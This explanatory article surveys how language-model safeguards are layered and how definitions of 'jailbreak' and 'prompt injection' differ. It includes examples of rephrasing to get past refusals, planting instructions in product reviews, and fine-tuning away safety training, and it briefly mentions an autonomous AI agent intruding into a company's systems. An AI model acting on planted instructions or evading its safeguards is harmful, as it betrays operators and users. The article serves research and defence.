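# Jailbreaking language models: what counts as a jailbreak, and what red-teaming studies have shown

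## Who restricts a language model, and by what means

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. A model that can explain a chemistry lesson may also be able to explain how to make a poison, so the companies that build and sell these models limit what the models will do. A jailbreak is an input, or a whole conversation, that gets a model to do something one of those limits is meant to prevent. Researchers disagree about how broadly to define the term, and whether something counts as a jailbreak depends largely on who set the limit and where in the product it was applied.

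### Four parties and one chatbot

An online shop that wants a chatbot to answer questions about orders and returns might rent a model, because training one from scratch would cost far more than the shop could spend. The developer is the company that trained the model and set its basic rules. The platform is the company that runs the model on its computers and decides who may have an account. The shop is the operator, because it builds a product on the model and adds its own rules. The customer typing into the chat window is the user.

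The developer and the platform are often the same company, as when a shop rents a model directly from OpenAI. But Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network* page lists AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft as places where companies get Claude, so a shop can also use Anthropic's model through a cloud company's platform.

The companies' own documents use these words differently. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, uses "developer" for a customer who builds on the model, here the shop. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* uses "user" for everyone who submits inputs, including both the shop and its customers. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training to shape Claude's values, Askell and Carlsmith use "operator" and "user" in the senses given above.

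The four parties have different levels of authority. OpenAI ranks instructions from highest to lowest authority: "root" rules, which nobody can override from inside a conversation; OpenAI's other rules; the operator's instructions; the user's instructions; and guidelines, which context alone can displace. Text that the model comes across, such as a web page or a quoted email, has no authority unless someone higher up grants it some. If a customer asks the shop's chatbot to talk like a pirate, the request switches off a default against swearing, unless the shop has told the chatbot to stay polite. If the shop itself asks for help with a bomb, a root rule overrides the request. This ranking comes from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to it in the August 2026 update.

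OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company wants a small set of hard rules that nobody can override and a larger set of defaults that operators and users can change. Askell and Carlsmith similarly say that Claude should respect reasonable product decisions without asking for a justification, so the shop need not explain why its chatbot must avoid politics. The same reply can therefore be a failure in one product and ordinary in another. For example, ChatGPT can write a poem about autumn, but the shop's chatbot would break a rule by doing so if the shop has limited it to orders and returns.

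### Where a restriction can sit

**Usage policy and contract.** Some restrictions exist only in writing. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid uses ranging from weapons development to academic dishonesty, as well as circumventing OpenAI's safeguards. Anthropic forbids bypassing its guardrails without prior authorisation, citing as examples jailbreaking and prompt injection (untrusted text that overrides the model's instructions from an application or its user). The developer or platform writes these terms, and the shop can add its own for its customers.

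A policy gives the company grounds to act after a breach, but it cannot itself block a reply. Anthropic's possible actions range from a warning to closing the account. Someone can break the policy without bypassing a safeguard. For example, Anthropic requires customer-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI, so a shop that passes its chatbot off as a human employee breaks the policy. Anthropic also points out that a user whose request is blocked has not necessarily violated anything.

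**Refusal training.** After a model has learned from general text, the developer trains it further to decline certain requests. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's safeguards and fine-tuning teams discuss which behaviours Claude should and should not show. Claude learns to decline help with harmful illegal activities and to recognise attempts to generate malicious code. For conversations about self-harm, Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, an online crisis-support organisation, so that Claude would respond with care instead of simply refusing to engage.

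Because this training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, the model keeps its tendency to refuse wherever it is used, including in the shop's chatbot. This can keep the model from writing a harmful reply at all. But the tendency is only learned, and OpenAI gives several reasons why its models fall short of the Model Spec: training lags behind the document and sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, real use produces situations that no training covered, and a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that do not carry over. In a breach, the model answers a request that it normally declines. Users sometimes achieve this just by rephrasing a request or splitting it up, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on AI risks.

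The shop's own rules mostly go in the **system prompt**, a set of standing instructions placed before the customer's messages. The shop might tell the chatbot to discuss only orders, returns and products in stock, and never to promise a discount. Such rules take almost no effort to write or change, and they cover matters too specific to one shop for a developer to train a model on. Their weakness is that the system prompt reaches the model as text, much as the customer's messages do, and has priority only because the developer trained the model to give it priority. A breach may be trivial (the chatbot does a customer's homework) or expensive (it promises half off a sofa). Customers usually cannot see these instructions, so they can break a rule without knowing it exists.

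Platforms use the system prompt too. When Anthropic's automated checks detect possible attempts to produce spam or malware, the company can add instructions to Claude's system prompt during the conversation.

**Classifiers.** A classifier is a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and can block them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair. One checks the model's reply as the model produces it, and the other checks the user's input, partly to catch attempts to get around the first. The researchers trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of harmful and permissible kinds of content, so they can revise the list and retrain when a new threat appears. Because a reply can look harmless without the question that prompted it, the follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), has classifiers judge each reply in the context of its conversation. To save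 computing power, it uses a more computationally intensive check only on content that a lighter one has flagged.

The developer or platform usually runs the classifiers, but an operator can add its own, and OpenAI supplies moderation tools for this purpose. With a classifier in place, a customer sees a forbidden reply only if the model writes it and the classifier fails to block it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls layering safeguards in this way "defence-in-depth" and argues that it may be necessary because each safeguard has known gaps. It rates content filters as very effective against misuse but notes that they need extra computing power and remain vulnerable to some attacks.

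**Account checks and monitoring.** The platform also controls who can use the model and monitors their use over time. Anthropic blocks fraudulent sign-ups and forbids banned customers to return through another account. It also summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for each account to find misuse that no single message would reveal, such as an automated influence operation made of harmless-looking posts. OpenAI revokes access when it detects someone using its tools to plan violence, according to its *Our commitment to community safety*.

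Monitoring often works too late to stop the first bad reply, but it can prevent later ones. The model may behave exactly as its developer intended even when this layer is breached, for example when a banned person opens a second account or a thief uses the shop's access key. Account checks can also loosen restrictions. Anthropic lets security and life-science professionals apply for adjusted safeguards, so two people who send the same request may meet different limits.

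### Models that anyone can download

Safeguards sometimes block people doing legitimate work. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was investigating an intrusion into its own systems by an autonomous AI agent. It first tried leading commercial models, but they refused because the evidence contained real attack commands, which their safeguards treated as material for an attack. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, a model it ran on its own machines.

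It could do so because GLM 5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights and run it. A central question in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is what happens to the layers of restriction once a model's weights are released. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the company that makes the GLM models, so this account of the drawbacks comes partly from a firm that releases open weights. After release, the developer can no longer choose who uses the model, filter its inputs and outputs, watch for abuse or withdraw a faulty version. Tse and colleagues conclude that the safety training is the only one of the developer's protections that continues to apply.

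Someone with the weights can also undo that training by briefly fine-tuning the model on a small number of harmful examples, and even ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning can weaken it. If one capable team removes the safeguards and publishes the modified model, others can download it without having the skill to make it themselves.

Products built on open-weight models can still have restrictions beyond those built into the weights. If the shop downloads such a model and runs it on its own servers, it becomes the platform as well as the operator. It can write a system prompt, install classifiers and close the accounts of abusive customers, so its customers face much the same layers of restriction as before. These precautions don't affect someone who downloads the same model at home. That person faces only the restrictions the developer built into the weights, and perhaps a licence whose breach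 the developer is unlikely to notice.

Filtering the data from which a model first learns, before refusal training, gives longer-lasting protection. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this to keep a model from learning certain dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues count filtering among the most durable defences available, since filtered models resist harmful fine-tuning far better than models patched after training. However, a user can still give the model the missing information, for instance through a search tool. Strictly speaking, filtering removes an ability, whereas the other layers restrict the use of one, so rewording a prompt cannot make the model recall what it never learned.

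Developers can also delay releasing a model's weights, a step they cannot reverse. Vetted security partners first tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, wider access through a hosted service followed, and the full weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete. Until then, the safeguards that depend on hosting were still in place.

### From Unix jails to ChatGPT

The word "jailbreak" is older than language models. In 1979 programmers working on the operating system Unix added a command, chroot, that confines a program to one part of the computer's files. Programmers came to call the confined area a jail, and FreeBSD, a descendant of Unix, later used "jail" as the name of a stronger version. Breaking out meant reaching files outside that area. After 2007 the modern use took hold among iPhone owners who removed Apple's restrictions to install software that Apple had not approved.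 This use probably derives from the Unix term.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users began getting past its refusals the same day. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, a blog post by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, already used the borrowed word "jailbreaking" and collected several methods that people had found by that evening.

The comparison with phones is misleading because jailbreaking an iPhone changes the software on the owner's own device, whereas a chatbot user usually changes only the input to somebody else's service, which has terms of use. The model on the company's servers stays the same, and its restrictions still apply to the shop's next customer. Unlike an escaped Unix program, the user gains no new access to the machine, only a response that the model could already produce. The phone analogy fits open-weight models better, because a person who retrains a downloaded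 model to stop refusing makes a lasting change to their own copy.

People also try to get past restrictions to improve them. Red teaming means trying to make a system fail to learn where it is weak. The name comes from war games, in which a "red team" plays the enemy; American planners used it during the Cold War, with red standing for the Soviet side. In computer security, red teams are specialists who attack an organisation's systems with its permission and report how they got in. AI companies now red-team their models and safeguards. Anthropic, for example, has experts in terrorism, radicalisation and child safety test its models with difficult prompts, and it runs a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws in its defences.

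## What counts as a jailbreak

Two red teams can see the same replies from the same model and still report different numbers of jailbreaks because they define jailbreaks differently. Researchers who attack image-recognition software have shared benchmarks for comparing their results. According to the thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), one obstacle to building similar benchmarks for language models is that there is "no standardized definition of a valid jailbreak". Existing definitions mostly agree on obvious cases, such as a user tricking a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, but differ on almost all borderline ones.

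### Definitions in use

The closest thing to an official definition comes from NIST, the US government's standards institute, whose guidance is voluntary. The glossary in its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", such as getting past a refusal to misuse the model. It defines a direct prompting attack as one that the system's primary user carries out by sending it queries.

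On this definition, a jailbreak is always a deliberate act by the person using the system, carried out through the prompt. An attempt counts even if it fails, because the test is what the user was trying to do. The subject need not be dangerous, since "restrictions placed on model outputs" could be of any kind. Vassilev and colleagues use separate terms for some related techniques, including prompt injection, prompt extraction (getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions) and "fine-tuning circumvention" (retraining a model to remove its refusals).

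MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques attackers use against AI systems. Its *LLM Jailbreak* entry covers adversaries who get a model to ignore, circumvent or override its safety behaviour or guardrails "to elicit outputs the model is intended to withhold". They may do this with prompts or by "modifying model weights or safety mechanisms". So a person who downloads an open-weight model and trains it to stop refusing has jailbroken it by MITRE's definition but not by NIST's.

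Developers also define the word. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the return of one of the company's models, defines jailbreaks as "techniques that bypass a model's safeguards" and treats "bypass" as a synonym. In a later post about the same model, Anthropic describes jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". This definition is narrower because "prompting" excludes retraining and "unusual" may exclude plainly worded requests.

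Microsoft had defined jailbreaks more broadly in June 2024, as techniques that "can cause the failure of guardrails" (its word for safeguards). Microsoft includes cases where the system violates its operator's policies, and it counts long conversations and ordinary social persuasion as techniques.

### A definition in symbols

Experimenters need a definition they can apply consistently across thousands of trials. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give one in mathematical notation in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"). They describe a jailbreak as an adversarial procedure that aims to make a safety-trained model violate its safety policies.

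To illustrate the notation, suppose a developer has trained a language model that tutors maths never to give the answer to a sum, so that pupils do the work themselves. If a pupil asks for 17 + 25, the model refuses and gives a hint. This harmless request can stand in for a harmful one.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| `M` | A language model, treated as a function that takes a prompt and returns a response | Any model |
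| `M_a` | A model that has had safety training (the "a" is for "aligned") | The tutor |
| `P_harm` | A harmful prompt that `M_a` would normally refuse | The request for 17 + 25 |
| `T` | The transformation that the attacker applies to the prompt | Some change to the request |
| `P_j` | The jailbreak prompt that results | The changed request |
| `R_t` | The response of `M_a` to `P_j` | The tutor's reply |
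| `Judge` | A function that takes a response and a prompt and returns true or false | A person checking whether the reply gives the sum |

Three lines then make up the definition:

```
P_j = T(P_harm)
R_t = M_a(P_j)
The jailbreak succeeds if Judge(R_t, P_harm) = true
```

The attacker changes a request that the model would refuse, the model responds to the changed version, and a judge decides whether the response fulfils the intent of the original. The judge returns true if the tutor replies "42". It returns false if the tutor replies with a short story about the numbers 17 and 25, even though the tutor did not refuse and the story may be a good response to the changed request.

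The judge gets the original prompt, `P_harm`, rather than the transformed one, `P_j`, because, as Xu and colleagues point out, the transformation may change the wording so much that the new prompt no longer shows what the attacker wanted.

Most of the difficulty lies in the judge, because the formula specifies what the judge compares but not how it should treat a partial or wrong answer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) handle this more carefully in a parallel definition, which separates the judge a study uses, `J`, from the true criteria for success, `s`. Where a company policy defines what is undesirable, `s` is the decision an expert would make about whether the response broke that policy. Researchers rarely have access to `s`, so they use `J`, which is often a poor substitute, and then draw conclusions as though they had measured `s`.

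A precise definition can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues note that a study could define undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Everyone would agree on the count, but it would have nothing to do with safety.

Their version is looser than Xu and colleagues' in two other ways. The transformation may leave the prompt unchanged, so a plain request can count as an attack. The attacker may also change the system's settings, including its system prompt, instead of the request.

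### What the formula leaves out

`M_a` takes one prompt and returns one response, so the formula doesn't cover conversations with several turns. A pupil might arrive at 42 over several messages, none of which is a changed version of the original question. The formula could treat the entire conversation as a single prompt, but the tutor would have written part of that prompt, so `T` would no longer be something the attacker did to `P_harm`. Xu and colleagues do include multi-turn attacks in their survey, so their notation is narrower than their idea of a jailbreak.

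MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, deliberately limits its method for classifying jailbreaks to single prompts sent to a finished model. It tests each system under normal and adversarial conditions, with no memory carried over between tests, so that any difference in results is easy to interpret. It also assigns every attack to exactly one category, so that different organisations label it the same way. These rules make sense for a benchmark whose results an auditor may want to reproduce. But a definition of jailbreaking limited to single prompts would be too narrow, because it would exclude conversations that Microsoft and MITRE both count.

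The formula also has no term for a classifier outside the model. Suppose the tutor writes "42" and a classifier deletes the reply before the pupil sees it. `R_t` contains the answer and the judge returns true, but the pupil never receives it. Another survey with the same label, *SoK* (2025), covers this case by counting an attack as successful only if it gets past both the model's safety training and any guardrail that checks the prompt or the response.

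The formula also causes trouble in the opposite case, where a model would readily answer a request but a classifier blocks it first. Such a request fails the formula's first condition because the model itself would not normally refuse it. Read literally, the formula therefore doesn't count getting the request past the classifier as a jailbreak, even though the classifier was the only safeguard. Xu and colleagues discuss input and output filters as defences, so they presumably would not accept that result. Reading `M_a` as the whole product instead of the model alone would avoid it. Chouldechova and colleagues come close to this by defining their target as a "system" with settings.

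The restriction to harm is harder to justify. `P_harm` has to be harmful, and the attacker has to be seeking a violation of safety policies, so the maths tutor example fits only if we pretend it involves harm. But nothing in the mechanism depends on harm, as Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed experimentally in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They made models refuse harmless school maths, in some cases with a system prompt and in others by further training, and then ran eight known jailbreak methods against them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded the problems to mention alarming things such as bombs, which triggered the model's existing refusals. The jailbreaks worked on the maths problems as they do on dangerous requests. Replacing "harmful" with "restricted" is the only change the formula needs to cover all these cases, as well as an operator's business rules.

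### Whose restriction has to give way

Vassilev and colleagues do not specify in their jailbreak entry who must have placed the restriction. Their entry for the broader term "misuse enablement" refers to technical restrictions that the system's owner imposes. Because the restrictions must be technical, breaking a written usage policy isn't enough if no safeguard stood in the way. Microsoft explicitly includes operators' policies. Xu and colleagues refer only to the model's safety policies, which in practice are usually the developer's.

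There is sharper disagreement over which safeguard must fail when a system has several. In June 2026 a hacker announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported the company's reply. A spokesperson said a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with a high-risk activity such as developing a bioweapon. Getting the model to continue after a refusal did not qualify, according to the spokesperson, because the strongest protections were classifiers that ran separately from the model.

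This test has some merit when a developer relies on classifiers to prevent the worst outcomes, because getting past the model's refusal then reveals little about whether those outcomes are possible. But the test would exclude much of the research on jailbreaking. Nikolić and colleagues, for instance, mostly attacked models whose only restriction was a system prompt or some extra training. A company that sells a model also has an obvious interest in a definition that few incidents meet.

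Anthropic soon departed from the narrow test. Its 30 June post on redeploying the model described "minor" jailbreaks, which get past the classifiers but only for requests that are very unlikely to be harmful. These still defeat a core safeguard, as the narrow test requires, but that test also requires the result to be dangerous.

### Whether the model would have refused anyway

Xu and colleagues count an attack as a jailbreak only if the model would normally refuse the prompt. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) similarly describes jailbreaks as producing outputs that a model is "explicitly designed to refuse". This condition matters because a pupil who tricks the tutor into giving an answer has achieved nothing if the tutor gives answers to anyone who asks. MLCommons accordingly holds that testers need a standard set of prompts that models refuse before they can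 decide whether a jailbreak has worked. Version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark first measures how a text-only system responds to 1,200 prompts in twelve risk categories, sent without any jailbreak technique.

It can be unclear what a model "normally" does, because it can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. When Nikolić and colleagues told their Llama 3.1 models not to answer maths questions, the smallest refused only 69.5% of them and the largest 78.3%. An attack that got the smallest model to reply to every question would look like a complete success, but about three in ten of those replies would have come without the attack. Counting each reply as a jailbreak would credit the attack with many replies it did not cause, so studies have to compare refusal rates with and without the attack.

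A model designed to refuse a request may still be likely to answer it, because training does not always work as intended. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, a user who gets such an answer by asking plainly has not jailbroken the model. The same request can be a successful attack under Chouldechova and colleagues' definition, because they allow the prompt to stay unchanged and look at whether the response breaks the policy. Their approach suits a developer who wants to know how often the policy fails, but it is less suited to testing whether a particular technique works better than asking plainly.

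Kadali and Papalexakis do not apply their own condition consistently. They tested a defence on a version of Llama 3.1 whose refusals somebody had already removed, and reported that it blocked 78% of "jailbreak attempts", although the model had no refusals left to bypass. They had a good reason to use this model, because with the original safety training in place they could not have told whether their defence or the training had stopped an attack. But "jailbreak" here means a type of prompt, however the model responds to it. Elsewhere it means an event in which a safeguard fails. MITRE also writes of "jailbroken" models, meaning models in a lasting condition. Some of the disagreement over definitions comes from people using one word for these different things.

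### Intent

NIST's definition of a jailbreak depends on the user's intent. Xu and colleagues refer to the procedure's aim, and MITRE refers to "adversaries". Anthropic's definition, "techniques that bypass a model's safeguards", and Microsoft's depend on what the technique does, although the word "technique" suggests that someone is using it for a purpose.

Requiring intent distinguishes attacks from faults. If the tutor sometimes gives away an answer when nobody is trying to make it do so, the developer has a bug to fix but no attacker to guard against. But intent rarely shows in a record of the conversation. A pupil trying to trick the tutor and one who is merely confused can send identical messages and get the same failure, so the developer can't tell which message was an attack.

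Intending to get past a restriction is different from intending to do harm, and NIST requires only the first. A pupil who tricks the tutor in order to check a finished answer means no harm but still intends to circumvent the rule. Xu and colleagues use the phrase "malicious intent", but they apply it to the original prompt, not to the person who sends it. Their judge can therefore mark a researcher's test as a success without implying that the researcher means harm.

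Definitions also differ over who must have the intention. Vassilev and colleagues say it must be the primary user. If an outsider plants instructions in a document for the model to read, they call that indirect prompt injection, a different attack. Microsoft treats such planted instructions as one of the two basic ways a jailbreak can happen.

### Harm and usefulness

The Anthropic spokesperson's test made dangerous help part of the definition, but most other usage does not. When OpenAI (2026) announced rewards for people who find safety flaws in its products, it excluded "jailbreaks" that only make a model use rude language or repeat what a search engine would easily find. It put the word in quotation marks, perhaps out of reluctance. Anthropic also used the word, in quotation marks, for techniques that make Claude reveal its system prompt. The company does not try to prevent these because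 it publishes those prompts itself.

Both companies are deciding what deserves a response, which they can do without defining "jailbreak". Microsoft makes this distinction most clearly. A jailbreak is a technique, so it should have no severity of its own, and the severity of an incident should depend on its consequences. A trick that produces an embarrassing reply from one user's chatbot may also make an automated system act on a stranger's instructions. If the definition included harm, the same trick would count as a jailbreak in one product but not in the other.

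Usefulness is a separate matter from harm. "42" is useful and harmless. Dangerous instructions with a mistake in every line are useless, whatever the person who asked for them intended. Xu and colleagues' judge must weigh this somehow, because a response that fulfils the intent of the request presumably has to be some good. Nikolić and colleagues instead measure two things. Their success rate is the share of prompts to which the model gives any response other than a refusal. Their measure of usefulness is the share of those responses that are correct. They then compare the second figure with the accuracy of the same model before anyone restricted it:

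```
jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy
```

If the tutor's underlying model gets 90 sums in 100 right, but only 45 after a jailbreak, the tax is 50%. Nikolić and colleagues chose maths because anyone can check the answers. Judging a bomb design takes an expert, and a judge who sees only the jailbroken reply cannot tell whether the unrestricted model would have done better. The tax varied from almost nothing to 92%, even among attacks that got past refusals about equally often.

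All the models in that experiment date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but the distinction between breaking a restriction and giving a useful answer is still in use. Anthropic's 2026 draft scheme for grading jailbreaks lowers the grade when a technique produces many outputs and only some of them work, because the attacker still needs the expertise to pick those out. A tutor that answers "43" has broken its restriction without helping the user. Calling that a jailbreak with a useless result preserves more information than a yes-or-no label.

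### Six hard cases

The table applies five of the definitions to the tutor. For Xu and colleagues' definition, it still treats asking for the answer to a sum as harmful, because otherwise the definition would exclude every row. For Anthropic's definition, it uses the later wording, about unusual ways of prompting.

| Case | Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | Xu and colleagues | Anthropic | MITRE | Microsoft |
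|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accidental bypass.** A pupil chatting about a shopping list happens to get a total. | No | No | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| **Wrongly refused harmless request.** The tutor mistakes a question about a date for a sum, and the pupil finds a way round the refusal. | Yes | No | Yes | Only if the developer meant to block it | Yes |
| **Ordinary persuasion.** A pupil pleads for the answer, with no trickery, and gets it. | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
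| **A request the rules never foresaw.** A pupil asks for a French essay, and no rule covers essays. | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Retraining an open-weight model.** Someone downloads the tutor and trains it to stop refusing. | No; "fine-tuning circumvention" | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| **An authorised tester's attempt.** The developer pays someone to get answers out of the tutor, and the tester succeeds. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |

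Whether the accidental bypass counts as a jailbreak depends on intent. The pupil with the shopping list was not trying to circumvent anything, so it is not a jailbreak under the definitions from NIST, MITRE, and Xu and colleagues. Anthropic's and Microsoft's definitions leave open whether someone can use a technique without knowing it. It seems better not to count a single accident. If the pupil notices what happened and does it again on purpose, the second time is a jailbreak under any of the definitions that cover ordinary prompts.

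Wrongly refused requests are common enough to matter. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, as a safety margin, and this can stop a programmer who only wants to debug some code. Anthropic uses "minor jailbreak" to mean getting such a request through. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, this is not a jailbreak, because nobody asked for anything harmful. Under MITRE's, it depends on whether the developer intended the block, as with a deliberate safety margin, or did not, as when the tutor withholds dates.

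Persuasion is a difficult case for Anthropic because pleading is not unusual and its spokesperson dismissed coaxing a model past its refusals. Microsoft lists social persuasion as a jailbreak technique. Truthful explanation is different from pleading. If an AI tutor's rules let teachers see answers and a teacher truthfully says they are one, the tutor follows its rules when it gives the answer, so nobody has bypassed them.

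All five definitions exclude the French essay because no safeguard stood in its way, but this agreement depends on how the policy is read. The developer might have meant the tutor to leave all homework to the pupil and not thought of essays. An expert who judged the reply by the policy's purpose, as Chouldechova and colleagues' `s` allows, could then call it a violation. The essay would count as a jailbreak because of a gap in the rules, even though the user could not have known there was anything to get past. It is better to count such cases as failures of the policy.

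The sources disagree most clearly on whether retraining a model counts as a jailbreak. MITRE counts it, as do Nikolić and colleagues, who list fine-tuning among their eight attacks. Xu and colleagues exclude attackers who can fine-tune the model, to focus on weaknesses in the model's own behaviour.

Whether a tester has permission makes little difference to whether an attack counts as a jailbreak. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) increased the reward it offers invited testers for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards to $50,000, which suggests that it counts authorised attacks as jailbreaks. A paid tester does the same things to the same safeguards as an adversary, though MITRE's term "adversaries", read strictly, might exclude the tester.

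The definitions from NIST and from Xu and colleagues both give a definite answer in every row, but NIST's answers fit better with how people use the word "jailbreak". Xu and colleagues get definite answers partly by leaving out every restriction that does not concern harm, which excludes the minor jailbreaks that Anthropic counts and the maths experiments of Nikolić and colleagues. NIST's definition includes both. It also covers conversations of any length, since users can send as many queries as they like, and classifiers as well as refusals, since both restrict output.

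NIST's definition is not enough on its own. Many people would call a downloaded model jailbroken if its refusals had been trained out, but NIST uses a different term for this. A rude word and a working weapon design can both come from jailbreaks in NIST's sense, so the label doesn't indicate whether the result is cause for concern. And because an attempt counts whether or not it works, a tally of jailbreaks is meaningless without the number that succeeded and the test used to judge success.

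Intent is the hardest part of the definition to establish. Testers in a laboratory know what they were trying to do, but a developer reviewing real conversations can see only what the user typed and what the model did. It is more practical for the developer to count any input or conversation that got the model to do what a restriction was meant to prevent, even though this will include some users who weren't trying to get around a restriction.

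## Attacks on the model, on the application and on the host

Suppose the online shop finds that the model it rents produced a lot of password-stealing software overnight. A customer may have persuaded the chatbot to fulfil requests it would normally refuse. Somebody may have planted instructions in a product review, which the chatbot read while answering an innocent question about a sofa. Or a thief may have found the shop's access key and used the model without going through the shop's website.

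If a customer overcame the model's safeguards by persuading the chatbot, the event was a jailbreak. The planted review is a prompt injection. It defeats the application's distinction between trusted text from the shop, which the model should obey, and untrusted text in reviews, which it should only read. The theft is an infrastructure attack, meaning an attack on the accounts, keys, servers, software or stored weights that a company uses to run and sell a model. Replacing the key would stop the thief but not the customer or the author of the review.

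It is fairly easy to tell infrastructure attacks from the rest. Researchers have argued for years about where jailbreaking ends and prompt injection begins.

### Willison's objection

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. He explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programs use the language SQL to give a database commands. A carelessly written program takes whatever a visitor types into a form and pastes it into such a command. If the visitor's text is itself SQL, the database cannot distinguish it from the programmer's code and runs it.

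Applications built on language models have the same weakness. When a customer asks a shop's chatbot about a sofa, the application joins the shop's system prompt, the customer's question and perhaps some product reviews into one text for the model to read. Willison described this in a 2025 talk as "gluing together trusted instructions and untrusted input".

The new term soon spread to attacks it was not meant for. In a post of March 2024 called "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing", Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying the first when they meant the second. On his definitions, prompt injection attacks an application that joins untrusted input to a trusted prompt, while jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into the model itself. He also gave a test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces: "if there's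 no concatenation of trusted and untrusted strings, it's not prompt injection". (Concatenation means joining pieces of text end to end.)

The January 2024 edition of NIST's guidance did not follow this distinction. It had separate sections on direct and indirect prompt injection, and it put jailbreaking in the direct one. Willison wrote that Vassilev and colleagues "misclassify" jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. Their arrangement makes some sense if the aim is to group attacks by who carries them out, because in both cases the attacker may be the user. But it fails Willison's test, because someone who coaxes a model with no system prompt into explaining how to make a poison has not joined any text to anybody's instructions. The 2025 edition lists jailbreaks under "direct prompting attack" and has a separate entry for prompt injection, so the objection applies to the 2024 edition.

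NIST was not alone in this. Schulhoff (2024) wrote in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* that, until a conversation on X changed his mind, he had taken prompt injection to mean tricking a model into doing something bad and jailbreaking to mean tricking it into breaking a company's terms of service, which made jailbreaking the narrower term.

The distinction matters because a shop that regards prompt injection as a kind of jailbreak may expect the model's developer to train it away. But refusal training mostly teaches a model to recognise dangerous requests, and a request to email a customer's address to a certain account doesn't look dangerous. Whether the model should comply depends on who is asking, which is hard to tell once the application has put all the text into one prompt.

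### Goal and mechanism

Damianakis and Psounis treat the two terms as answers to different questions in PIAtlas (October 2026), one more survey with the label *SoK*. They define a jailbreak by its goal and its target: it attacks the model's own safety training to get content that the model has learned to refuse. They define prompt injection by how it works, which they set out in symbols. Slightly simplified:

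```
C = ⟨s, u, d⟩
R = the model's response to C, after the attacker has put the text x into u or d
The injection succeeds if JUDGE(R, O) = true
```

Everything the model reads, `C`, consists of the system prompt `s`, the user's message `u`, and data `d`, such as web pages, emails and reviews. The model is supposed to follow `s` and `u` and treat `d` only as information. An attacker's text is a direct injection if it is in `u` and an indirect one if it is in `d`. `O` is the attacker's objective, and the judge checks whether the response achieves it by breaking the rules in `s` or going against what the user wanted. Because a model can respond differently to the same text, the attacker looks for the text `x` that is most likely to succeed.

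Imagine that a rival furniture seller plants a review telling the chatbot to recommend the rival's sofas. The system prompt `s` says to recommend only products in stock, and an honest customer's message `u` asks for a comfortable sofa. The review, which contains `x`, is part of `d`. If the chatbot recommends the rival's sofa, the injection has succeeded, even though a safety team would find nothing wrong with the reply. Xu and colleagues' formula for a jailbreak starts from a harmful prompt, whereas `O` here can be anything.

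Under these definitions, an attack can be an injection, a jailbreak or both. The rival's review is only an injection. Coaxing a poison recipe out of a bare model is only a jailbreak, because there are no instructions from an application or a user to override. If the planted review made the shop's chatbot give out the poison recipe, it would be both. Damianakis and Psounis also connect the difference to the ranking of instructions by authority. An injection lets text with less authority override text with more, at any level below the top, while a jailbreak targets the top level, the rules that the developer trained into the model.

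Their definition of a jailbreak, like Xu and colleagues' formula, leaves out requests that only a classifier would block. MITRE's definition covers these requests because it includes guardrails.

Prompt injection is now a problem outside the laboratory. Damianakis and Psounis cite an attack that took data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, without the victim clicking on anything. They also cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found injections at more than 12,000 of them, or about one in 100,000. Most attempts fail. In two public contests, only about 2% of the distinct entries achieved their objective. But one planted page can affect everyone whose assistant reads it, so an attack can be worthwhile even with a low success rate. OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) have said that organisations can contain prompt injection but not eliminate it.

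### Injection as the way in

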